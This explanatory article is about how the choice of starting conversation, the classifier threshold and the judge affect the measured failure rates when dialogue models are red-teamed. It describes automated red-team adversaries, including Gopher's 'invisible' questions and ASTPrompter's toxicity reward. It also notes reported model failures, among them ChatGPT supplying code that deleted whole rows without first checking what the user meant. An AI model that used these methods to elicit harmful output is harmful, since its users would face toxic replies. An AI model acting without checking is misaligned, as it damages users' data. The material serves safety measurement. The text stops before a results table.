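# Choosing the starting conversation when red-teaming a dialogue model

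## What a starting state is and why it changes the result

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find its failures before users do. With a chat model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes the next reply in a conversation, this usually means sending messages, collecting the replies and counting the bad ones. The count depends on the model, the messages and any text already in the conversation when the test begins. A model that answers politely after an opening question about recipes may answer differently after twenty turns of insults, so the tester has to decide which conversation to start from.

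### The parts of a test

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) give an early, simple example in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Gopher also wrote half a million test questions, and a smaller classifier judged which of the chatbot's answers were offensive. When asked about its worst pet peeve, the chatbot replied that it had many, but that it was really annoyed when people asked it stupid questions. The classifier labeled 58.6% of the replies containing the phrase "stupid questions" as offensive.

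The chatbot here is the target model, the model being tested (some papers call it the "defender"). The copy of Gopher that wrote the questions is the red-team model, also called the "adversary" or "attacker", which writes the user's side of a test conversation to find failures. The classifier is the judge, which decides whether a reply counts as a failure. In recent work, the judge is often a large language model with written instructions.

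The starting state is everything in the conversation before the tester's search begins or, if there is no search, before the model writes the reply being measured. In the pet-peeve test, it was only a hand-written passage showing Gopher how to behave, which Gopher needs in order to act as a chatbot. Commercial chat products use a system prompt for much the same purpose, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the user's first message. Any system prompt is part of the starting state. A starting state could also be forty turns of a real conversation about a tax return. A stored stretch of conversation used as a starting state is called a prefix. A prefix is on-policy if the target model wrote the assistant's turns in it, and off-policy if another model or a person wrote them.

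The starting state is separate from what the red-team model adds later, although the same text can serve as either. Perez and colleagues also generated whole dialogues of up to eight turns per speaker, in which the red-team model read the conversation so far before writing each new message. For some of these dialogues, they used a question produced by an earlier search as the opening message and let the red-team model continue from there. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) also separates the two stages. A model first writes "conversation starters", which set the topic and tone, and the later turns adapt to the target's replies. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), which borrows a technique called adaptive stress testing, the adversary likewise starts from a given state and looks for likely steps from there to a failure.

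A test report needs to describe both the start and the search, because the search can move the result on its own. With the same hand-written passage in place, questions from the untrained red-team model drew offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot 3.7% of the time. After Perez and colleagues trained the red-team model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for offensive replies, the figure passed 40%. (The trained model had hit on one trick: 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.)

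### Why the history matters

A language model computes its reply from the whole conversation, not just the last message. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 everyday conversations built around this fact. In one, raw chicken touches a cutting board, and some turns later the user proposes to prepare tomatoes on the same board, with no sign that anyone has washed it. Simply giving advice on slicing tomatoes would be fine in a conversation with no earlier turns, but it is a failure here. The history therefore affects both what the model does and what counts as a failure, so a judge has to read it too. Perez and colleagues found that classifiers that ignored the dialogue history had poor accuracy.

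Of the 16 models that Deng and colleagues tested on such conversations, the best dealt properly with the hidden risk in about 93% of them and the worst in about 3%. Part of the difficulty was interpreting the photographs that came with many of the messages, since 14 of the 16 models did better when written descriptions replaced the pictures.

Longer histories also affect a model's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracked models that initially refused harmful requests while a simulated user kept pressing them. The share of safe replies kept falling even as the user's messages became safer overall. If replies depended only on the current message, they should have become safer too. The result is consistent with replies depending on the history, though the study does not establish that accumulated context is the only cause.

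### The measured failure rate

The number that comes out of a test can be written as a formula:

**F(D) = the average, over starting states *h* drawn from *D*, of P(failure | *h*, model)**

Let *h* be one starting state. *D*, the starting distribution, is the population of starting states that the tester samples from, together with their relative frequencies. P(failure | *h*, model) is the probability that the model fails when it starts from *h*. The outcome can vary because chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting state can produce a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. In practice, the tester draws many starting states from *D*, collects a reply to each, and divides the number of failures by the number of replies.

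If a red-team model takes part, the definition of the probability should include its method and number of attempts. The number of attempts can greatly change the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 tries at each request, and the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

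Every reported failure rate is a rate for some *D*, whether or not the tester names it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the behavior of unreleased OpenAI models from conversations with earlier ones, and describe the forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

The choice of *D* can change the rate by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, reports that 17.8% of the model's replies broke the harassment policy on a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models were handling badly. In production traffic, meaning the conversations that real users have with a released model, OpenAI expected about 0.056% of turns to break it. The first rate is roughly 320 times the second. Differences in grading may account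 for some of the gap, and OpenAI called the traffic estimate experimental, but most of the gap presumably comes from picking hard conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that error rates on the difficult set "are not representative of average production traffic".

Two traffic estimates may not be comparable if they come from different simulation methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the earlier card gave 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed its simulation method substantially between the two cards, so the lower figure should not be read as a sixfold improvement.

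### A ranking that reverses

The choice of *D* can change the order of the models as well as the size of the numbers. Suppose that conversations with a chatbot are ordinary, tense or abusive, and that a developer is comparing models A and B. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of starting state | Share of traffic | A fails | B fails | A's failures per 100,000 replies | B's failures per 100,000 replies |
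|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Tense | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Abusive | 0.2% | 5% | 2.5% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.0386% | 0.0532% | 38.6 | 53.2 |

When the starting states fall into groups, F(D) is the sum of each group's failure rate multiplied by its share of the starting states. For model A in traffic, this is 0.98 × 0.02% + 0.018 × 0.5% + 0.002 × 5% = 0.0386%, or 38.6 failures per 100,000 replies. Model B has 53.2 failures per 100,000, so A is safer.

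Another tester, who wants to see plenty of difficult cases, might take the same number of conversations of each kind. Model A's rate would then be (0.02% + 0.5% + 5%) / 3 = 1.84% and model B's would be (0.04% + 0.5% + 2.5%) / 3 = 1.01%, so B would now be safer by a wide margin.

Neither tester has made an error. A does better than B by 0.02 percentage points in ordinary conversations and worse by 2.5 points after abuse, so the two models perform equally well overall when there is one abusive conversation for every 125 ordinary ones. The traffic above has one for every 490, so A does better overall. In a product that attracted four times as much abuse, B would do slightly better.

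The mix also determines which failures the tester reads. In traffic, about half of A's failures arise in ordinary conversation. On the equal mix, more than 90% of A's failures follow abuse, and fewer than one in 250 arise in ordinary conversation. Engineers who worked only from the equal-mix failures would spend their time on abusive users and hardly notice the problem that most users encounter.

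The starting state also affects how accurate the judge needs to be. A judge that is good enough for a hard test set can be useless for estimating a rare failure in ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the expected measured rate is the true failure rate times the share of failures the judge catches, plus the rate of good replies times the share of them it wrongly flags. On the equal mix, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand would put model A at 1.75%, close to the true 1.84%. In traffic, the same judge would report about 135 failures per 100,000 instead of 38.6, and most of the replies it flagged would be harmless.

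### Three questions a test can answer

Which *D* is right depends on what the tester wants to know.

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a failure can happen at all. One example is enough to show that it can, and the tester may start from any state a user could plausibly reach. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and do not hold it to their standards for measurement. Hard starting states are useful for this purpose because they produce a failure in fewer conversations. A hundred abusive conversations with model A would have a 99.4% chance of turning up at least one failure, compared with about 2% for a hundred ordinary ones. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because it suggests low risk for the kind of conversation tested but doesn't show whether other kinds are safe.

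Estimating how often a failure will happen in use is a separate task that requires a lot of data and a *D* close to production traffic. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

The third question is which of two models is safer. Answering it requires only the correct order, but a difficult test set can get the order wrong as well as giving rates that are far too high. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one OpenAI model to the next. Difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while replaying representative conversations did so 92% of the time. The order is guaranteed to hold for every choice of *D* only if one model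 does at least as well as the other from every kind of starting state.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT, compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced on conversations about self-harm. On a fixed set of difficult prompts the two were level, with 93.4% and 93.7% of replies acceptable. In long dialogues with a simulated adversarial user the new model did worse, at 90.1% against 96.7%. In experiments with live users OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses. The company released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. The tests also differed in ways other than their starting states, so the starting states alone cannot explain the disparity, but anyone who saw only one of the three results would have formed a different or an overconfident view of the update.

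OpenAI now says it tests alignment using fixed test sets, observation and replay of real use, and AI agents that search for failures, each "useful for answering different measurement questions".

Starting states come from four main sources. Testers can take ordinary human conversation and keep the text that scores below a chosen threshold on a safety classifier, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic or unsafe. They can begin with toxic or provocative talk. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), for example, opens with a hateful statement and measures the model's answer. They can have people or models write openings for the test. Or they can take prefixes from real user conversations and have a new model write the next reply, which is called resampling. Resampling becomes deployment simulation when the sample is representative and the aim is to predict an unreleased model's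 failure rates.

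## Sorting a corpus with a safety classifier and a threshold

Ordinary and toxic starting states often come from the same corpus of human text. The corpus is too large for anyone to read through, so a safety classifier sorts it. The tester makes several choices in this process, and each one changes the starting distribution.

### From corpus to pool

The tester first picks a corpus, such as a forum archive or a log of chatbot conversations. They then decide whether the classifier will score the last message, the whole prefix, or the prefix and the assistant's reply.

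Scoring only the last message is simple, but it leaves out the conversation before it. Scoring the whole prefix can exceed a classifier's length limit. Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores only the first 501 characters of its input, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). A tester who submitted a forty-turn conversation would get a score for only its opening lines.

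Another approach is to score every message separately and drop any conversation with a flagged message. This avoids the limit but produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Replies can be harder to classify than prompts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reason about a text and then label it safe or unsafe. On one benchmark with both prompts and replies, the model flagged 88% of the unsafe prompts but only 55% of the unsafe replies, at similar false-alarm rates.

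A simple classifier can produce the score. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned from labeled examples, then adds the products and a constant to get a total, *z*. The score is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. The score can also be the probability that a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, gives to "unsafe" as the next word.

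The tester then sets a threshold and keeps the texts on one side of it. The tester can also divide the scale into bands and draw from each. RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from the web, used four bands. Finally, someone should read a sample of both kept and rejected texts by hand, since the classifier makes mistakes in both directions.

### What a score of 0.5 means

By convention, many studies set the threshold at 0.5, including ASTPrompter, which used it to filter its opening conversations. But Hartmann and colleagues found work that used 0.7 for Perspective scores, and they note that studies often don't report their threshold. In *WildChat*, a paper on a corpus of a million chatbot conversations, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for the open-source classifier Detoxify after some initial experiments. Ahmed and colleagues chose 0.25 after trying their filter on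 validation data.

A score of 0.5 means "even odds" only if the classifier is calibrated. If people labeled the whole corpus, they would then find half of the texts scoring about 0.5 unsafe, and nine in ten of those scoring about 0.9. Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. The researcher groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

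Guard models are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found average calibration errors above 10% even for the better models, with large differences between datasets. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, so moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 may change very little.

Calibration on one corpus doesn't carry over to another with a different share of unsafe text. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose, generously, that the scores were perfectly calibrated on that set. A text scoring 0.5 would then be equally typical of toxic and non-toxic text, so its score would be no evidence either way. In a corpus where 1% of texts are toxic, the chance that this one is toxic would still be 1%. More generally, for a score *s* and a share *p* of toxic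 texts in the new corpus:

**odds that the text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)**

With *p* at 1%, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8%, and the score has to reach 0.99 for the probability to be 50%. The formula assumes that toxic and harmless texts in the new corpus each resemble their counterparts in the old one, which is probably not quite true.

### What lands in each pool

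A tester can sort a corpus without calibrated scores, but needs to know how often the classifier errs at the chosen threshold. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

If 1% of a corpus of 100,000 conversations are unsafe, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations and 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones. Only 15% of the 5,850 flagged conversations are therefore unsafe (the classifier's precision). The other 94,150 conversations form the "clean" pool, which still contains 100 unsafe ones.

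Precision is this low because unsafe conversations are rare, and a judge has the same problem with rare failures. On a test set that was half unsafe, the same classifier at the same threshold would have 95% precision.

The table shows what happens when the tester moves the threshold. The figures are invented but roughly what a single classifier could produce.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged | Precision | Clean pool | Unsafe in clean pool |
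|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 15,820 | 6% | 84,180 | 30 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 5,850 | 15% | 94,150 | 100 |
| High | 64% | 0.5% | 1,135 | 56% | 98,865 | 360 |

A tester who wants ordinary starting states will prefer the low threshold, even though it discards 14,850 harmless conversations. The high threshold is better for collecting toxic conversations, but it misses more than a third of them, probably the subtler ones. No single threshold gives good versions of both pools, so a tester who needs both can set two and discard the conversations that score between them.

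A few unsafe conversations in a clean pool can produce a large share of the failures found there. Model A in the earlier invented comparison failed in 0.02% of ordinary conversations and 5% of abusive ones. Suppose it starts once from each conversation in the middle row's clean pool, and the unsafe conversations there are as provocative as the abusive ones. It would fail about 19 times after ordinary conversations and 5 times after the 100 unsafe ones. With the high threshold, nearly half of the failures that the tester attributed to ordinary conversations would follow unsafe ones.

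The flagged pool is much easier to check by hand than the clean one. Reading 200 flagged conversations would pin down the 15% precision to within about five percentage points. A tester who read 300 conversations from the middle row's clean pool would have a 73% chance of finding none unsafe, but that result would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 1%, the rate in the unsorted corpus. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need to read about 3,000 conversations and find none unsafe.

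Some developers choose the threshold with an explicit rule. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security filter, picks the setting with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) among those that wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless texts, because users of a live filter start to ignore its alarms above roughly that rate. Someone sorting a corpus has no such users and may reasonably accept more false alarms. The report also finds the threshold each data source would need for the same false-positive rate, and shows how much those thresholds vary. This check is more useful for sorting, because if the thresholds vary a lot, a single one will be too strict for some sources and too lenient for others. Anyone who combines forum posts with chat logs runs this risk.

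### Recall when false alarms must be rare

A classifier with good accuracy can still have very low recall at a strict threshold. The classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained had an average recall of 76.9% across nine safety benchmarks at the default threshold of 0.5, but it flagged 15.3% of safe texts. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 5% of safe texts cut recall to 46.0%, and raising it until it flagged only 1% cut recall to 13.8%.

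At the strictest setting, those averages would give a flagged pool of 1,128 from the corpus of 100,000 conversations, and 138 of those flagged would be unsafe. The other 862 unsafe conversations would be in the clean pool, making it 0.87% unsafe, compared with 1% for the unsorted corpus. A real corpus might give better results, because benchmark texts are probably harder to classify than most everyday chat. But recall also dropped steeply on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, from 88.4% at a 6.7% false positive rate to 27.3% at a 1% rate.

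The model's reasoning caused much of the problem. When the classifier gave its label without reasoning first, average recall at 1% false positives rose to 40.0%, although overall accuracy was lower. Reasoning pushed scores toward 0 or 1 even when they were wrong, and no threshold can separate mistakes from correct detections that score equally high. Another model gave one harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end.

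Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than reading the probability of its label. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered without reasoning first, recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with label probabilities. On several benchmarks, recall with stated confidence was zero at that rate. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use only a few distinct values, so a tester can't set the threshold precisely enough.

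Averaging the scores from the two modes seems to be an easy improvement. On the related task of detecting answers that a source document does not support, the average generally matched or beat the better of the two modes.

### Classifiers that disagree

Two reasonable classifiers can sort the same corpus into quite different pools. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier, on the user messages in WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of them and Moderation 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, about a third of the messages that at least one flagged. When the researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so the two disagreed mainly because one had missed a toxic message. Detoxify would flag nearly one in twenty of the messages that Moderation passed as clean.

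The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many toxic messages both classifiers missed. Detoxify flagged 62% of the messages that Moderation flagged. If it caught the same share of all toxic messages, about 13% of user messages were toxic, and nearly 3% of all messages were toxic but flagged by neither classifier. The true figure could be higher, because classifiers tend to miss the same subtle messages, or lower, because some of the flags were wrong.

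The kind of toxicity flagged also matters. Of the user messages that Moderation flagged in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual. A tester who used these messages as toxic starting states would learn a lot about how a model handles sexual requests but little about how it handles insults or threats.

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) used three classifiers to study attacks on a chatbot. They found that Toxic-bert, a Detoxify model, was the least sensitive and a safety classifier from Meta's ParlAI project was the most sensitive. Perspective fell in between and was closest to human judgment. They used a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective and the developers' defaults for the other two. In WildChat, with the threshold lowered to 0.1, Detoxify flagged more user messages than Moderation did. A classifier's sensitivity therefore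 depends on its threshold, and a report that names only the classifier doesn't fully describe the filter.

### Scores that change

A hosted classifier can also change without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after Perspective had first scored it. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences in each of its four score bands, but the top band now held about 5,000 and the bottom one nearly 49,000.

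The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the replies of 37 models at different times. Rescoring them all moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd in the ranking by share of toxic replies.

Rescoring the replies but keeping the old scores for the prompts creates a subtler error. The newer version of Perspective was more lenient, so the old "toxic" group included many prompts that would now score below the threshold. Milder prompts draw milder replies, so the models looked safer after toxic prompts than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both prompts and replies. They advise researchers to record the date of every score and to keep a control set of texts to rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too.

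Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective filter on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to check some of the old pools.

Switching to another hosted service doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's moderation service is available under a single "latest" name, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Downloadable guard models, such as Llama Guard, stay fixed, but their input includes a written definition of harm, so the tester has to save that text along with the model.

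If a classifier takes a language model's internal activations as input, updating the language model can also change the classifier's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a classifier as damaged if its false positives at least double, or fall by at least half, at the old threshold. AUROC, a popular summary of classifier quality, can miss this damage because it measures only how well the scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones, and the ranking stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

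### Errors that fall on particular conversations

A classifier's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, so false positives change what is in the clean pool as well as shrinking it. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues' review of later research found that Perspective flags too much African-American English, too much LGBTQ content and too many slurs that members of a group use among themselves. It also misses much of the hatred directed at marginalized groups, especially when the writer only implies it. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

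A clean pool from such a classifier contains too few harmless conversations by and about these groups, and lowering the threshold to make the pool cleaner will generally remove more of them. If the target model is rude to people who write in a certain dialect, a test that starts from this pool may barely show it. The flagged pool includes polite conversations that only mention an identity. A model will usually answer those politely, which makes it look better at handling abuse than it is.

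Classifiers also make errors when a message's meaning depends on its context. A classifier that scored each message alone would find nothing toxic in the *DailySafe* conversation about raw chicken and the cutting board, so the conversation would go into the clean pool. Classifiers have made the opposite error too, labeling replies that object to hate speech as hateful.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the classifier measures the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score against human labels for political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A conversation in which someone calmly asks how to poison a neighbor's dog doesn't obviously fit that definition, so a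 tester interested in dangerous requests needs a different classifier.

### One classifier as both filter and judge

Suppose a tester keeps the starting conversations that score below 0.5 on a toxicity classifier, then uses the same classifier to count toxic replies. If the classifier misses implied hatred, conversations containing it pass the filter. When the target model replies with more implied hatred, the classifier misses that too, and the report shows a harmless reply to a harmless conversation. If the classifier gives a dialect toxicity scores that are too high, the filter removes conversations in that dialect before the target model sees them. The tester can't see either error in the report, because the same classifier produced every number in it.

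Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective on a large scale to remove text from training data, to label examples for toxicity research, and then to grade the resulting models.

A second classifier with different weaknesses can expose the problem. Mehrabi and colleagues built a defense that used Toxic-bert to detect a toxic reply and find the words responsible. The defense then hid the parts of the input that had led to those words and had the model try again. They tested it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. One round of the defense removed 81% of the toxic replies as measured by Toxic-bert, but 31% as measured by Perspective and only 23% as measured by the ParlAI classifier.

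The defense did reduce toxicity, but reporting only the first number would have greatly overstated the effect. Part of the gap may instead arise because toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three, so the replies it flagged were probably the most blatant and may be easier to fix.

The same method can also confirm a result. When Mehrabi and colleagues let their attacker choose its messages using Toxic-bert alone, the attacks worked about as well according to the other two classifiers as when the attacker used all three. This is good evidence that the attacks produced real toxicity and did not just exploit a quirk of Toxic-bert.

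The second judge should be trained on different labels from the first. Detoxify, for example, was trained on data that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, released for three public competitions, so it and Perspective apply similar definitions of toxicity. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a classifier trained on other labels. When two judges disagree, someone still has to read the replies to find out which is right.

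### Cheap classifiers and expensive judges

A strong reasoning model can follow the context of a whole conversation, but running one on millions of conversations is expensive. A logistic classifier over embeddings costs very little and can be surprisingly good. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill compared such classifiers with large commercial models on 17 sentence-sorting tasks. A logistic classifier using embeddings from a small language model often did as well or better when trained on only tens of labeled examples. Those tasks involved single sentences with two to four possible labels, which are easier to classify than an unsafe turn is to find in a long conversation.

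OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find "high-value data for evaluation", and aims to make safety tests more efficient. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the logistic classifier proposes conversations, the reasoning model labels them, and the labels train a better classifier for the next round.

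If a reasoning model read only the 5,850 conversations that the first classifier flagged, it would do about a seventeenth of the work of reading the whole corpus of 100,000. Suppose it caught 90% of the unsafe conversations among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. The resulting pool would contain about 860 conversations, 94% of them unsafe, compared with 15% after the first stage alone.

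The second stage can't recover the 100 unsafe conversations that the first one missed, however good the reasoning model is. If the classifier were retrained only on flagged conversations, it could keep missing them. Also sending the reasoning model a random sample from the clean pool could help the classifier learn from its misses, but learning would be slow because only about one in 940 conversations in that pool is unsafe.

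A corpus can also be sorted by signals other than toxicity. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. That is a weaker signal than the invented classifier above, whose flagged pool had 15 times the corpus's share of unsafe conversations, but it turned up failures that a toxicity classifier isn't designed to flag. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT, without first checking what the user meant, supplied code that deleted entire rows.

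## Starting from ordinary, non-toxic conversation

If a test opens with abuse and the target model replies with abuse, the tester can't easily tell why. The red-team model's message may have exposed a weakness, or the target may have been reacting to the opening and would have been abusive whatever came next. The Stanford paper *ASTPrompter* filtered toxic text out of its openings so that any toxic reply would be caused by the adversary rather than the opening.

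Abusive openings can make a red-team model look more effective than it is. Suppose a target model gives a toxic reply after 30% of abusive openings when the next message is ordinary, and after 45% when a red-team model writes that message. The red-team model has added 15 percentage points, so reporting only the 45% would overstate its effect threefold. If the same target gave a toxic reply after 3% of neutral openings with an ordinary message and 40% with the red-team model's, the red-team model would account for 37 of the 40 percentage points.

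A tester who runs the control with ordinary messages doesn't strictly need a neutral start, because the subtraction works for any opening. But a neutral start keeps the control rate low, which leaves more room for the search to show an effect, and it makes a single transcript easier to interpret. It probably also helps the red-team model learn. Some training methods compare two candidate messages and reinforce the one that drew the worse reply. If the opening alone is enough to produce a toxic reply, both candidates score high, and comparing them gives little information about the messages.

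### Adaptive stress testing

*ASTPrompter* takes its approach from a method used to test aircraft and cars. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester can almost always find some way to make a system fail. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any self-driving system to avoid a crash, but finding that crash doesn't help engineers much. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path from a start state to a failure.

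The search takes place in a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each step an adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of speed, and a probability model gives the chance of that disturbance in real life. If *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *x*ₜ is the disturbance, the adversary tries to

**maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the path ends in a failure**

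The adversary learns by reinforcement, with a reward of log p(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at each step. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. The adversary also receives a fixed bonus if the path ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the "miss distance" if it doesn't. For two aircraft, the miss distance is how far apart they were at their closest. The penalty lets the adversary learn from near misses before it has caused any failure. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary will first look for any failure, then for a more likely one.

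The tester fixes the start, *s*₀, before the search begins, so a path's probability doesn't include how common its start is. A likely path from a rare start may therefore matter less in practice than an unlikely path from a common one. To compare them, the tester has to multiply each path's probability by the frequency of its start, which requires an estimate of the starting distribution.

The starting point also affects which failures a search finds. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions in a simulation of a car approaching a crosswalk. They started the pedestrian two meters short of the middle of the nearer lane, then repeated the search from four meters short to show that a different start leads to different collisions. Early versions of the method needed a new search for each start. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019),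 in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, objected that this wasted computation and ignored what similar starts have in common, and developed a version that can handle many starts. A red-team model needs the same ability to work from thousands of different conversations.

Adaptive stress testing only requires a start where the failure hasn't happened yet, so the start doesn't have to be calm. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Ordinary flights almost never get that close, so the researchers used a model fitted to radar data to sample realistic starts that were likely to lead to a near collision. For encounters between three aircraft, they placed the planes on a circle and had them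 all fly toward its center, so that the planes would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

Even from these starts, the search found a near collision in only 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none existed. The same uncertainty applies when a red-team model finds no failures from a neutral conversation.

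Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems from the same start to find paths on which the new one fails and the old one does not. This is another way to deal with the attribution problem, because the adversary gets no reward for a start that makes both systems fail, however badly the new one behaves.

### ASTPrompter

In *ASTPrompter*, the state is the conversation so far, the disturbance is the adversary's next message, and the failure is toxic text. The openings come from a small collection of Reddit conversations in ConvoKit, a toolkit from Cornell University for analyzing conversations. The researchers divided 3,103 samples into 60% for training, 10% for development and 30% for testing, or roughly 1,860, 310 and 930. They kept only openings that scored below 0.5 for toxicity, presumably on Detoxify, which supplied the other toxicity scores in their experiments on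 smaller models. (The paper's text says that the results come from the test set, but the captions of its results tables name the validation split.)

The adversary's reward for each message is

**R = α R_φ(s′) + ζ R_φ(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / len(a)**

where *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the adversary's message and *s′* is the target's reply. R_φ is the classifier's toxicity score, from 0 to 1, and α, ζ and γ are weights that the tester chooses.

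The first term rewards a toxic reply. The second scores the message and reply together to catch pairs that are harmless separately but toxic in combination, such as a leading question followed by "yes". This term also rewards the adversary for writing a toxic message, even if the target answers politely.

The third term rewards messages that the target model would be likely to write itself. It uses the average log probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the message. Log perplexity is this average with its sign reversed, so a lower log perplexity means more predictable text. At a log perplexity of 3.07, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 1 in 22.

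To train the adversary, the researchers start from a Reddit opening and sample two candidate messages. The target replies to both, and the reward determines which message was better. The researchers repeat this from each reply, for up to three turns. Identity preference optimization then trains the adversary to favor the better message in each pair. Toxic replies are rare at first, so about half of the training pairs come from RealToxicityPrompts instead. For these pairs, they split a sentence opening from the dataset in two and train the adversary to prefer the real second half to its own continuation. Only part of the training therefore uses the neutral start, although all of the testing does.

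In the test, the adversary gets three turns starting from each held-out opening. The table compares the adversary with an untuned copy of the same model, which just continues the conversation, and with the most successful alternative method.

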